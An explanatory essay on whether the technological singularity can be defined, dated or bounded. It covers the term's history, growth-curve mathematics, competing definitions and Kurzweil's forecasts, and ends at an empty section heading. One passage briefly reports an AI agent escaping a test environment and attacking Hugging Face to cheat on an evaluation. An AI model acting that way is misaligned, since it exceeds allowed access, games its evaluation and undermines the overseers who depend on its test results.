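# Whether the technological singularity can be defined, predicted or bounded

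## Where the idea came from and the growth curves it uses

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technical progress becomes so fast or so strange that human affairs change fundamentally, in most accounts because machines more intelligent than people take over invention. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s. Another mathematician, I. J. Good, described a mechanism for it in 1965, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in the early 1980s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea and predicted that the singularity would occur around 2045.

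The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value, often because the function grows without limit nearby. Much of the debate is therefore about which growth curve technology follows. The idea also overlaps with transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan.

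### How the word entered use

The idea that technical progress would reach a breaking point is older than the term "singularity". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

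The word "singularity" goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a mathematician and friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Later writers, including Kurzweil, print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and Ulam does not say which of them supplied the word.

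Ulam's passage doesn't mention intelligent machines. It comes just after he quotes von Neumann's worry that people may one day lose interest in science and turn to other things. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. If the two mathematicians meant the term strictly, they had in mind something closer to unpredictability than to speed, but Ulam doesn't indicate whether they did.

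In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge connected the word "singularity" to a cause, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest citation is a short piece by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge compared the arrival of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition past which the world would be beyond human understanding. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, also complained that writers who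 wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected such an intelligence within thirty years. He distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who appeared to him to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. The term was already being used more loosely by then. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, also cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, credits Vinge with the idea but describes only a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up.

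Kurzweil's definition is closer to that looser one. In "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the date of about 2045 and tied the word to one change, in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their own brains. He also called the term a metaphor and denied that rates of change would ever become infinite.

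### Five growth curves

That denial follows from the mathematics. Some growth curves run to infinity on a definite date, and others never do, however steep they get.

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, so its percentage rate stays constant. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and the 128-fold increase from seven doublings is enough to cover the whole lake.

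In double-exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the percentage rate keeps rising. Kurzweil finds this pattern in the price-performance of computing. His explanation is that people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to size, so something twice as big grows at twice the percentage rate. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling.

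All five curves in the table start at 1. The units of time and size are arbitrary, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Time t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Double exponential: 2^(2^t − 1) | Hyperbolic: 6/(6 − t) | S-curve: 1000/(1 + 999/2^t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 | 7.9 |
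| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2 billion | 6 | 31.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 9 × 10^18 | no value | 60.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10^307 | −1.5 (meaningless) | 506 |

The hyperbola lies below the straight line until time 5. It overtakes the exponential only about a tenth of a step before time 6, when its formula divides by zero.

The difference comes from how long each curve takes to double. The exponential always takes one step to double, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time, and its value is finite at any date, however remote. The hyperbola takes 3 steps to double from 1 to 2, 1.5 to reach 4 and 0.75 to reach 8, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 6 steps, so infinitely many doublings happen before time 6.

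The growth law gives the same result. If x is size, exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx, where k is a constant, and hyperbolic growth obeys dx/dt = kx². Under the second law, 1/x falls at the constant rate k, so it reaches zero on a definite date, at which x has no finite value. In the table, 1/x starts at 1 and falls by 1/6 each step. Any power of x above 1 in the growth law gives such a date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

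A double exponential curve doubles in ever shorter intervals and soon reaches absurdly large values, but it does not go to infinity at any finite date. Its first doubling takes 1 step, its second about 0.58, its third about 0.42 and its fourth about 0.32. These intervals shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit. A rising growth rate therefore produces a finite-time singularity only if it rises fast enough.

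Even where a growth formula has a date at which its value becomes infinite, that date is a property of the formula. No measurable quantity becomes infinite, so a real process that has followed a hyperbola must depart from it before that date. The formula does not show whether the process will then level off, collapse or change into something else.

Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the hyperbola y = 1/x, but the growth he describes is exponential or double-exponential. He concedes in the same chapter that this growth stays finite and that the rupture lies in how events will look to unenhanced people. He also describes a "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The position of this knee depends on the range of the chart, because an exponential has no knee of its own. On a chart of 2^t up to time 10, the bend seems to come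 at about 7. On a chart up to time 20, it seems to come at about 17, and the entire first chart fits into the bottom thousandth of the new one. From any point on an exponential, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. To get a date from such a curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold on other grounds, as Kurzweil does with the expansion of human intelligence by a factor of millions.

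An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential early on. Its growth law is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. This is the exponential law multiplied by (1 − x/K), which is almost exactly 1 while x is small compared with K. The S-curve in the table, which has a ceiling of a thousand, is 3 percent below the exponential at time 5 and 6 percent below at time 6, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By time 10 it has reached only half the exponential's value. An S-curve with a ceiling of a million would be at 64.0 at time 6, the same as the exponential to one decimal place. Someone with data up to that point could not tell by eye whether the ceiling was a thousand or a million, or whether there was one at all. An S-curve is also easy to misread later, because it adds most per step at half its ceiling, when its percentage growth rate has already fallen by half.

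Very precise data would help distinguish an S-curve from an exponential, because a fall in the percentage growth rate shows up before the curve visibly bends. Knowing the ceiling independently would also help. The lily pads, for example, have to stop spreading when they run out of lake, and the owner could have learned this by measuring the lake but not by counting pads. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off. According to Fisher and Severini, he replies that new technologies take over from old ones in "a cascade of S-curves" whose overall shape remains exponential.

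### Transhumanism

The hope of remaking the human body through science is older than any of these curves. *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* (Coenen, 2014), a critical account by a German researcher in technology assessment, dates the beginnings of this hope to between 1870 and 1930. In 1872 the British explorer and author Winwood Reade wrote that science would one day transform human bodies and that people would work together for "the invention of immortality". In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined an injured physiologist who gives up his body to keep his brain alive, then described a future in which electrical links connect human minds.

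The biologist Julian Huxley titled a 1957 essay "Transhumanism". He proposed the word as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself by realising new possibilities of human nature, and he focused on poverty, disease and undeveloped talent rather than machines. The philosopher Max More introduced the technological sense around 1990, and says he arrived at the word independently. In Metanexus' *H+*, a 2009 essay, More defines transhumanism as both a philosophy and a cultural movement. It affirms that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through science and technology, and seeks to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form.

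Transhumanists propose several futures, one of which is a much longer life. A transhumanist manifesto from the early 2000s, which Coenen quotes, lists the inevitability of ageing first among the conditions that technology could redesign. Kurzweil expects people to live as long as they want, but notes that this is not quite the same as living forever.

Another is the enhancement of minds and bodies by drugs, genes or implants. Enhancement takes a person beyond the normal human range, whereas restoration returns a lost or missing function, as a hearing implant does for a deaf person. In an essay for Metanexus, More defends "morphological freedom", the idea that each person may alter their own body by their own standards.

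The remaining two involve computers directly. In a merger with machines, devices would connect the brain to outside computing power to extend a person's thinking. Kurzweil expects such links to the upper layers of the brain in the 2030s. Mind uploading would go further and transfer a mind from its brain to a computer, where it would run as software. Coenen calls uploading the core transhumanist vision. He reports that participants seriously discussed it at the first workshop of an American research initiative backed by the National Science Foundation.

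Coenen and More disagree about what unites these proposals. Coenen thinks transhumanism reduces people to minds and patterns of information, and likens its followers to the Gnostics, an ancient religious movement that saw the body as a prison. More replies to critics of this kind that transhumanists find the body marvellous but flawed, and that they want continual improvement rather than a final paradise. Coenen's description fits Bernal's physiologist well, and much better than it fits a person who wants gene therapy or twenty more healthy years. Coenen grants that not all transhumanists share all of the goals.

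More also holds that transhumanism is about shaping better futures rather than predicting specific ones. The singularity is a prediction, so a person can expect it without being a transhumanist, or want a longer life without expecting it. Kurzweil, who according to More resists the transhumanist label, connects the two. He describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between human biology and technology, after which no distinction between human and machine will remain. Good's account requires no change in human beings, since ultraintelligent machines design all the later ones once the first exists. Vinge's 1993 essay allows for both human enhancement and machines alone. Two of its four routes to superhuman intelligence start from people, one through closer links with computers and the other through biology.

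Progress in brain implants and genetics therefore bears heavily on Kurzweil's version, somewhat on Vinge's and hardly at all on Good's. Because so many versions are in use, the first question is what would count as a singularity and whether anyone living through it could tell. The second is whether people can forecast its date or what life would be like afterwards. Vinge gave a date but doubted that anyone could forecast life after it. The third is what would stop it, since the early part of a growth curve looks much the same whether or not the growth has a limit.

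## Competing definitions and whether anyone could tell it had happened

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reported that he called it a point of no return, similar to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon", though he conceded that people still die of disease and that robots are not yet walking the streets. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told an audience in May 2026 that they were standing in the foothills of the singularity. Albergotti (2026) reported that Hassabis takes the word to mean "the era that we're in", a definition that makes any claim to have reached the singularity true automatically.

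In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. Musk's description amounts to a definition, but it combines accelerating progress, machines that surpass people and irreversible change, any of which could happen without the others.

### Attempts to sort the meanings

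Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The accelerating-change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so people who expect the future to bring only as much change as the past will underestimate it. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI or another technology will arrive.

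Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is completely unpredictable. By analogy, a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the intelligence-explosion school, which holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

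A person can consistently hold all three core claims, which support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. On the strong event-horizon view, the forecast is worthless because nobody can know what those machines will do. On the strong explosion view, it underestimates the speed of progress because the trend reflects the pace of human engineers. These two views also conflict with each other, though less sharply, because a rapid rise to superintelligence is a prediction about what happens after such machines arrive.

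Yudkowsky also thought a definition was not enough to make a thesis. The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, had once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition.

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Yudkowsky's three schools correspond to the largest groups. The other six are technology that helps to make better technology; the arrival of superintelligence by any route; a "phase transition" to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity; a "complexity disaster", in which a more connected world becomes more productive but less stable until it reaches a crisis; the midpoint of an S-curve; and progress that becomes infinite at a finite date. He noted that few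 people, if any, find the last plausible.

People who agree on what a singularity is can still disagree about where it would happen and how long it would take. In Sandberg's scheme, it may be local, with one group pulling far ahead, or global, with the whole economy speeding up, and it may take hours or centuries. Some critics cited in his paper wanted to drop the term. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions no longer use it much.

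After editing a collection of essays by supporters and critics, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account of a singularity by the mid-21st century involves acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means that some quantity, such as computing power per dollar, grows at an increasing pace. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond human ones that an IQ score would no longer describe them. Eden distinguished accounts in which machines become superintelligent from accounts in which enhanced people do, and complained that the press confuses the two.

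These features are specific enough for critics to reject. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. Chaisson argues that the next step need not be more important than earlier ones on a cosmic scale. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a similar definition, in which the accelerating growth of some quantity results in a discontinuity in human history.

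Eden's formula fits Vinge and Good well, but he leaves out some other accounts that don't fit and stretches the terms to cover others. Ulam's recollection of von Neumann doesn't mention superior intelligence, and the S-curve definition doesn't require it. Eden also allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a break spread over decades is hard to distinguish from ordinary rapid change. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* is stricter, requiring the change to be over within about a decade of its start.

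### What each definition implies

The table takes Sandberg's nine meanings and adds the merger of people with AI that Kurzweil described in 2024.

| Definition | What people would observe if it were true | Does it yield a date? | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Measures of technology grow at a constant or rising percentage rate and transform human life | Only if someone chooses a threshold | The growth, yes; an irreversible transformation of life, no |
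| Self-improving technology | New tools shorten the work of making better tools | No | Yes, as it was long before AI |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | AI systems design better successors, with each step easier or faster than the last | Only with a model of the feedback | No; AI helps build AI, but people still direct the work |
| Superintelligence | AI far outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work | No | No; only in some fields |
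| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | Well-informed people can no longer foresee even the outline of what comes next | Not by itself; Vinge dated its cause | Undecided; nobody has said how badly forecasts must fail |
| Merger with AI (Kurzweil, 2024) | Links to computers multiply people's thinking power millions of times | About 2045 | No |
| Phase transition | A new kind of society or species succeeds the present one | No | No |
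| Complexity disaster | Growth and instability rise together until a crisis changes how the system works | Yes, from a fitted curve | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Yes, from a fitted S-curve | Nobody can know until well afterwards |
| Infinite progress | A measure passes every finite value before a fixed date | Yes, from the formula | No |

The definitions that yield a date do so by extrapolating a fitted curve, so the date can be trusted only if growth keeps following that curve. Good's and Vinge's definitions describe an event clearly enough to argue about, but they don't specify when it will happen.

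Of the definitions not yet met, the intelligence explosion is the closest. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. In August, however, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. This use of AI to build better AI is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Good's explosion also requires the gains to lead to further gains, and in his mechanism machines take over the design work.

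### Musk's claim

Musk justified his January statement by saying that AI is growing "exponentially" through better algorithms, chips and data. This supports the statement only under the accelerating-change definition. Under that definition, the statement was already true when Kurzweil wrote his 2005 book, because computing power had by then been growing exponentially for decades.

Musk's own description also includes AI surpassing human intelligence. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reported that later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. By that forecast, the singularity's defining event had not yet happened. The two statements are consistent only if "entered" means the early part of a longer process. Even then, a point of no return implies that people can no longer stop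 or reverse the process, and exponential growth doesn't show that.

Musk later applied the word to other events. In February, he described a social network where AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity, according to Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. In July, he applied the word to a set of advances that included a security breach. An agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

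The breach is the best evidence of the three for a loss of human control, but it does not establish one. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who would also expect an AI in a singularity to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models in the breach were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Marcus adds that a person at OpenAI started the test and that the company had not put its usual safeguards in place.

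Days later Musk argued that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That was true, and the evidence had grown since January. Axios reported that by early August OpenAI was briefing officials on Astra, a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and superintelligence means being far better than the best people at nearly everything intellectual, which is a much higher standard than "many things".

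Marcus compared the claims by Musk and Altman with several definitions and found that AI met none of them. He argues convincingly that Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines has not happened, since no implant makes its user much smarter. To test for superintelligence, he used ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and in the summer of 2026 he judged that AI could do at most two. He is less convincing on the prediction horizon, where he relies on an entrepreneur's social-media post and his own impression that people can still predict what will happen.

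Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 Musk predicted artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human ability in all areas, by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. This record is a good reason to discount Musk's forecasts. It matters less for a statement about the present, which other people can check once they know which definition Musk means.

### A singularity without infinity

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to the word "singularity". He noted that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which, unlike hyperbolic growth, has no mathematical singularity. Walsh called this objection a quibble. His main argument against runaway machine intelligence rests on limits to intelligence, though he expected machines to surpass people eventually.

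Ed Felten, another computer scientist, made the same point in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, and added that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment below the post. He wrote that human population growth had risen over the long run from 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent, and that if growth rates climbed far above today's, most people would call that a singularity, whether or not anything became infinite.

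The usual reply to Walsh's objection is that the word is a metaphor. In slides for a 2005 talk, Vinge (*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*) said he had borrowed it from both mathematics and physics. In mathematics, he noted, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and nothing there has to become infinite. A simple example is the function |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers. Its graph has a sharp corner at zero, so it has no single slope there, but its value there is zero. Eden traces the term to black holes and not to mathematics, which matches only the physics half of Vinge's explanation.

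Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, denied that infinity was relevant at all. He wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past. Critics had some reason to think he meant infinity, given the hyperbola in his 2005 book.

He illustrated the point with the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When three doublings took it from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million and changed the world, though the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart.

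This answers Walsh's objection, but it makes the singularity harder to recognise, since an exponential curve has no distinct point at which growth takes off. Kurzweil accepted this and agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event". On this point he is closer to Altman than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests, who contrasts an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's version with a gradual change in Altman's.

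Kurzweil was replying to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that people living through such a transition cannot perceive it. Kelly imagined cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are talking. The others have no idea what he means. Language changed everything, but the people acquiring it would have experienced only small steps. Hassabis seems to expect something similar. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes his prediction that in ten years people will realise that today they were standing in the foothills.

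Kelly's argument doesn't cover every version of the singularity. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have a disputed start and end, from a hard takeoff, which could be over in less than 100 hours. People would notice a hard takeoff, though perhaps too late to do anything about it. A soft takeoff would be hard to recognize, partly because there is no agreed way to measure how capable AI is.

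### Why the choice of scale matters

Walsh's second quibble was that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The philosopher Toby Ord developed this problem in detail in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses "singularity" only for a finite-time singularity.

Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, so they cannot agree on a single ranking of AI systems. Some measure it by averaging the results of many tests. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, a definition that could produce a different ranking. Even if everyone accepted one ranking, it would not determine how large the gap between two systems is, so researchers would still have to decide what numbers to give the systems.

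Chess shows how much depends on those numbers. Players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and on the standard scale each 400-point lead multiplies those odds by ten. Suppose a program starts at 2000 points and gains 400 every decade. Ignoring draws, its results against a player who stays at 2000 would be:

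| Decade | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 2800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 3200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's improvement is linear when measured by its rating, exponential when measured by its odds, and sharply diminishing when measured by its share of wins. As Ord points out, a claim that chess programs have improved "only linearly" is therefore partly a statement about Elo ratings. Similarly, a claim that AI in general is improving exponentially, or running into diminishing returns, is partly a statement about the scale used, unless there is a reason to prefer that scale.

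Human perception can also act as a scale that makes steady progress look like a takeoff. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, but people notice differences much more easily near their own level. Machines therefore seem to stand still for decades and then suddenly overtake them.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose an AI system fails at 6 percent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises along a hyperbola, from about 17 to 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100. After six years it is infinite because the system no longer fails. Over the same period, the success rate rises in a straight line from 94 to 100 percent.

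Ord compares this with the distinction in physics between coordinate singularities, which result from how people measure something and disappear when they measure it differently, and essential singularities, which remain in any coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an essential singularity at the centre and another singularity at the event horizon, which physicists took decades to trace to his coordinates. Musk, Altman and Kurzweil all chose the event horizon as their image, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it.

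The same distinction applies to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which would reach a coordinate singularity if it became infinite. The time horizon is the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model completes about half the time. If a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its time horizon is about 0.7 times its mean time between failures, so the horizon becomes infinite when that chance falls to zero. Current tests could not detect an infinite horizon because their longest tasks take people 16 hours. Even if they could, it would mean only that the model never fails at the kinds of computer work in the test. Ord notes that the model might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

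A true finite-time singularity does survive some changes of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, as with a quantity and its logarithm. The hyperbola 6/(6 − t) goes to infinity at time 6, and so does its base-2 logarithm, although the logarithm has reached only 2.6 at time 5. Growth that is merely faster than exponential can lose that property when the scale changes, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. The success rate in the reliability example is not similar to the mean time between failures, because the success rate can never exceed 100 percent.

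The property that survives is very hard to observe. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggested that people might detect an approaching singularity by looking for feedback loops with increasing returns, in which each gain in capability brings a more than proportional gain in the speed of progress. Ord counts such a finding as limited evidence. Whether a curve goes to infinity depends on its whole course, including how quickly later rounds of the feedback loop can be completed, and faster growth in one stretch can offset slow growth in another. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

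Definitions based on a threshold avoid this difficulty. Stretching or compressing a scale doesn't change which of two systems is better, or when a machine first outdid every person at a given task. Whether AI counts as superintelligent therefore depends on which tasks people put on the list and how they judge the results. Marcus and Brundage needed only ten tasks for their bet and a way to agree on whether a machine had done them, without any scale of intelligence.

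## The view that the date can be read from long-run trends

A forecaster who dates the singularity from a growth curve has to show that the curve will continue and that some point on it matters. Kurzweil has made the most sustained attempt to do both, and he has kept the same dates for two decades, 2029 for AI that matches people and 2045 for the singularity. He defines the singularity as an irreversible transformation of human life, which he later tied to the merger of people with AI.

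### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that the most common mistake in forecasting is to expect progress to continue at the pace people are used to. They make it because a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line. When the project to sequence the human genome began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

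Under Kurzweil's law, the pace rises because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, so better tools speed up their own improvement. He considers this a property of evolution in general and traces it from the first living cells, which took billions of years to develop, to inventions that now follow one another within a few years.

Computing illustrates Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, in which each new method takes over as the old one levels off. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes what he counts as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, but he expected three-dimensional circuits to continue the larger trend.

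His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. Even on a logarithmic chart, his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

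Calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The growth is doubly exponential, so the doubling time shrinks from 1.2 years in 2000 to eight months in 2045.

The chart is the strongest part of Kurzweil's case. The machines it plots came from many inventors using unrelated technologies, yet their price-performance followed a fairly smooth curve through two world wars and the Great Depression. Someone in 1930 could have extended that curve without being able to foresee the transistor.

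In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil derives the curve from a simple model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

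This is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets N, the amount people spend on computing, grow exponentially as well. Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution is a double exponential. In this model the second exponential comes entirely from spending, so if spending levelled off, progress would return to an ordinary exponential.

Kurzweil also considers the law dW/dt = W², which would produce a finite-time singularity. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thinks a double exponential fits the data better. He offers a second derivation based on how the value of a network grows. Bob Metcalfe proposed that this value rises with the square of the number of users. Kurzweil thinks this is too generous and uses the number of users times its logarithm instead. His choice keeps the growth finite, whereas Metcalfe's square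 in the same equation would have made it infinite on a definite date.

### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

To get a date for human-level AI from the computing curve, Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2023, and enough to match the brains of ten billion people in about 2049.

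The first of these dates is 2023 rather than 2029 because Kurzweil thinks AI needs more than hardware. He calls brain-sized computing power necessary but not sufficient, and the "software of intelligence" has no price curve to extend. He expected researchers to get this software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design. He also described a route he ranked lower, in which a system of neural networks would learn from written documents and eventually read all the world's literature. Today's language models learn in roughly this way.

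Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Most of the calculation is in his appendix, which puts world spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year, or a billion times $1,000. Once $1,000 buys as much computing power as all human brains together, a year's spending buys a billion times as much. His formula gives 2049 as the year this happens, but he also expects spending to grow, which would bring the date forward to around 2045.

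The arithmetic works, but it does not explain why a factor of a billion should mark the singularity. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, asks why the changes Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would not already count as profound and disruptive. It suggests that a billionfold excess makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

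Kurzweil is right that the dates depend little on the estimate for the brain. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing power than he assumed in 2005, the formula's date for $1,000 of computing to match one brain is only about nine years later. The dates depend far more on the doubling time. If it had stayed at the 1.2 years of 2000, $1,000 of computing would match one brain in about 2026 and all human brains in about 2066. With a constant doubling time of two years, those dates become 2044 and 2110.

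Progress in general is harder to extrapolate than the price of computing, because it has no unit. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was reasonable at the current rate, but that a century of such progress would take only 25 calendar years. His estimate implied that the machines would arrive around 2026, but nobody has built one.

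Kurzweil has not moved his two main dates. When his 2024 book came out, he said that 2029 was still accurate for both human-level intelligence and artificial general intelligence, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. The web page *Ray Kurzweil*, which collects his statements from 2022 to 2025, quotes him as saying that computing per dollar has improved 75 quadrillion times since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, close to the 59 that his 2001 formula gives for the same period. But an average over such a long period can't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking, as the double exponential requires.

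Kurzweil has changed his prediction of what will happen in 2045 more than he has changed the date. In 2005 he used the billionfold figure to compare new machine intelligence with that of the whole human race. In a later statement, quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he said humans will multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The publisher Penguin describes the 2024 book as predicting a millionfold enhancement by 2045. These are different quantities, and a growth curve would not ordinarily bring all of them to their thresholds in the same year.

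### Modis and the S-curve

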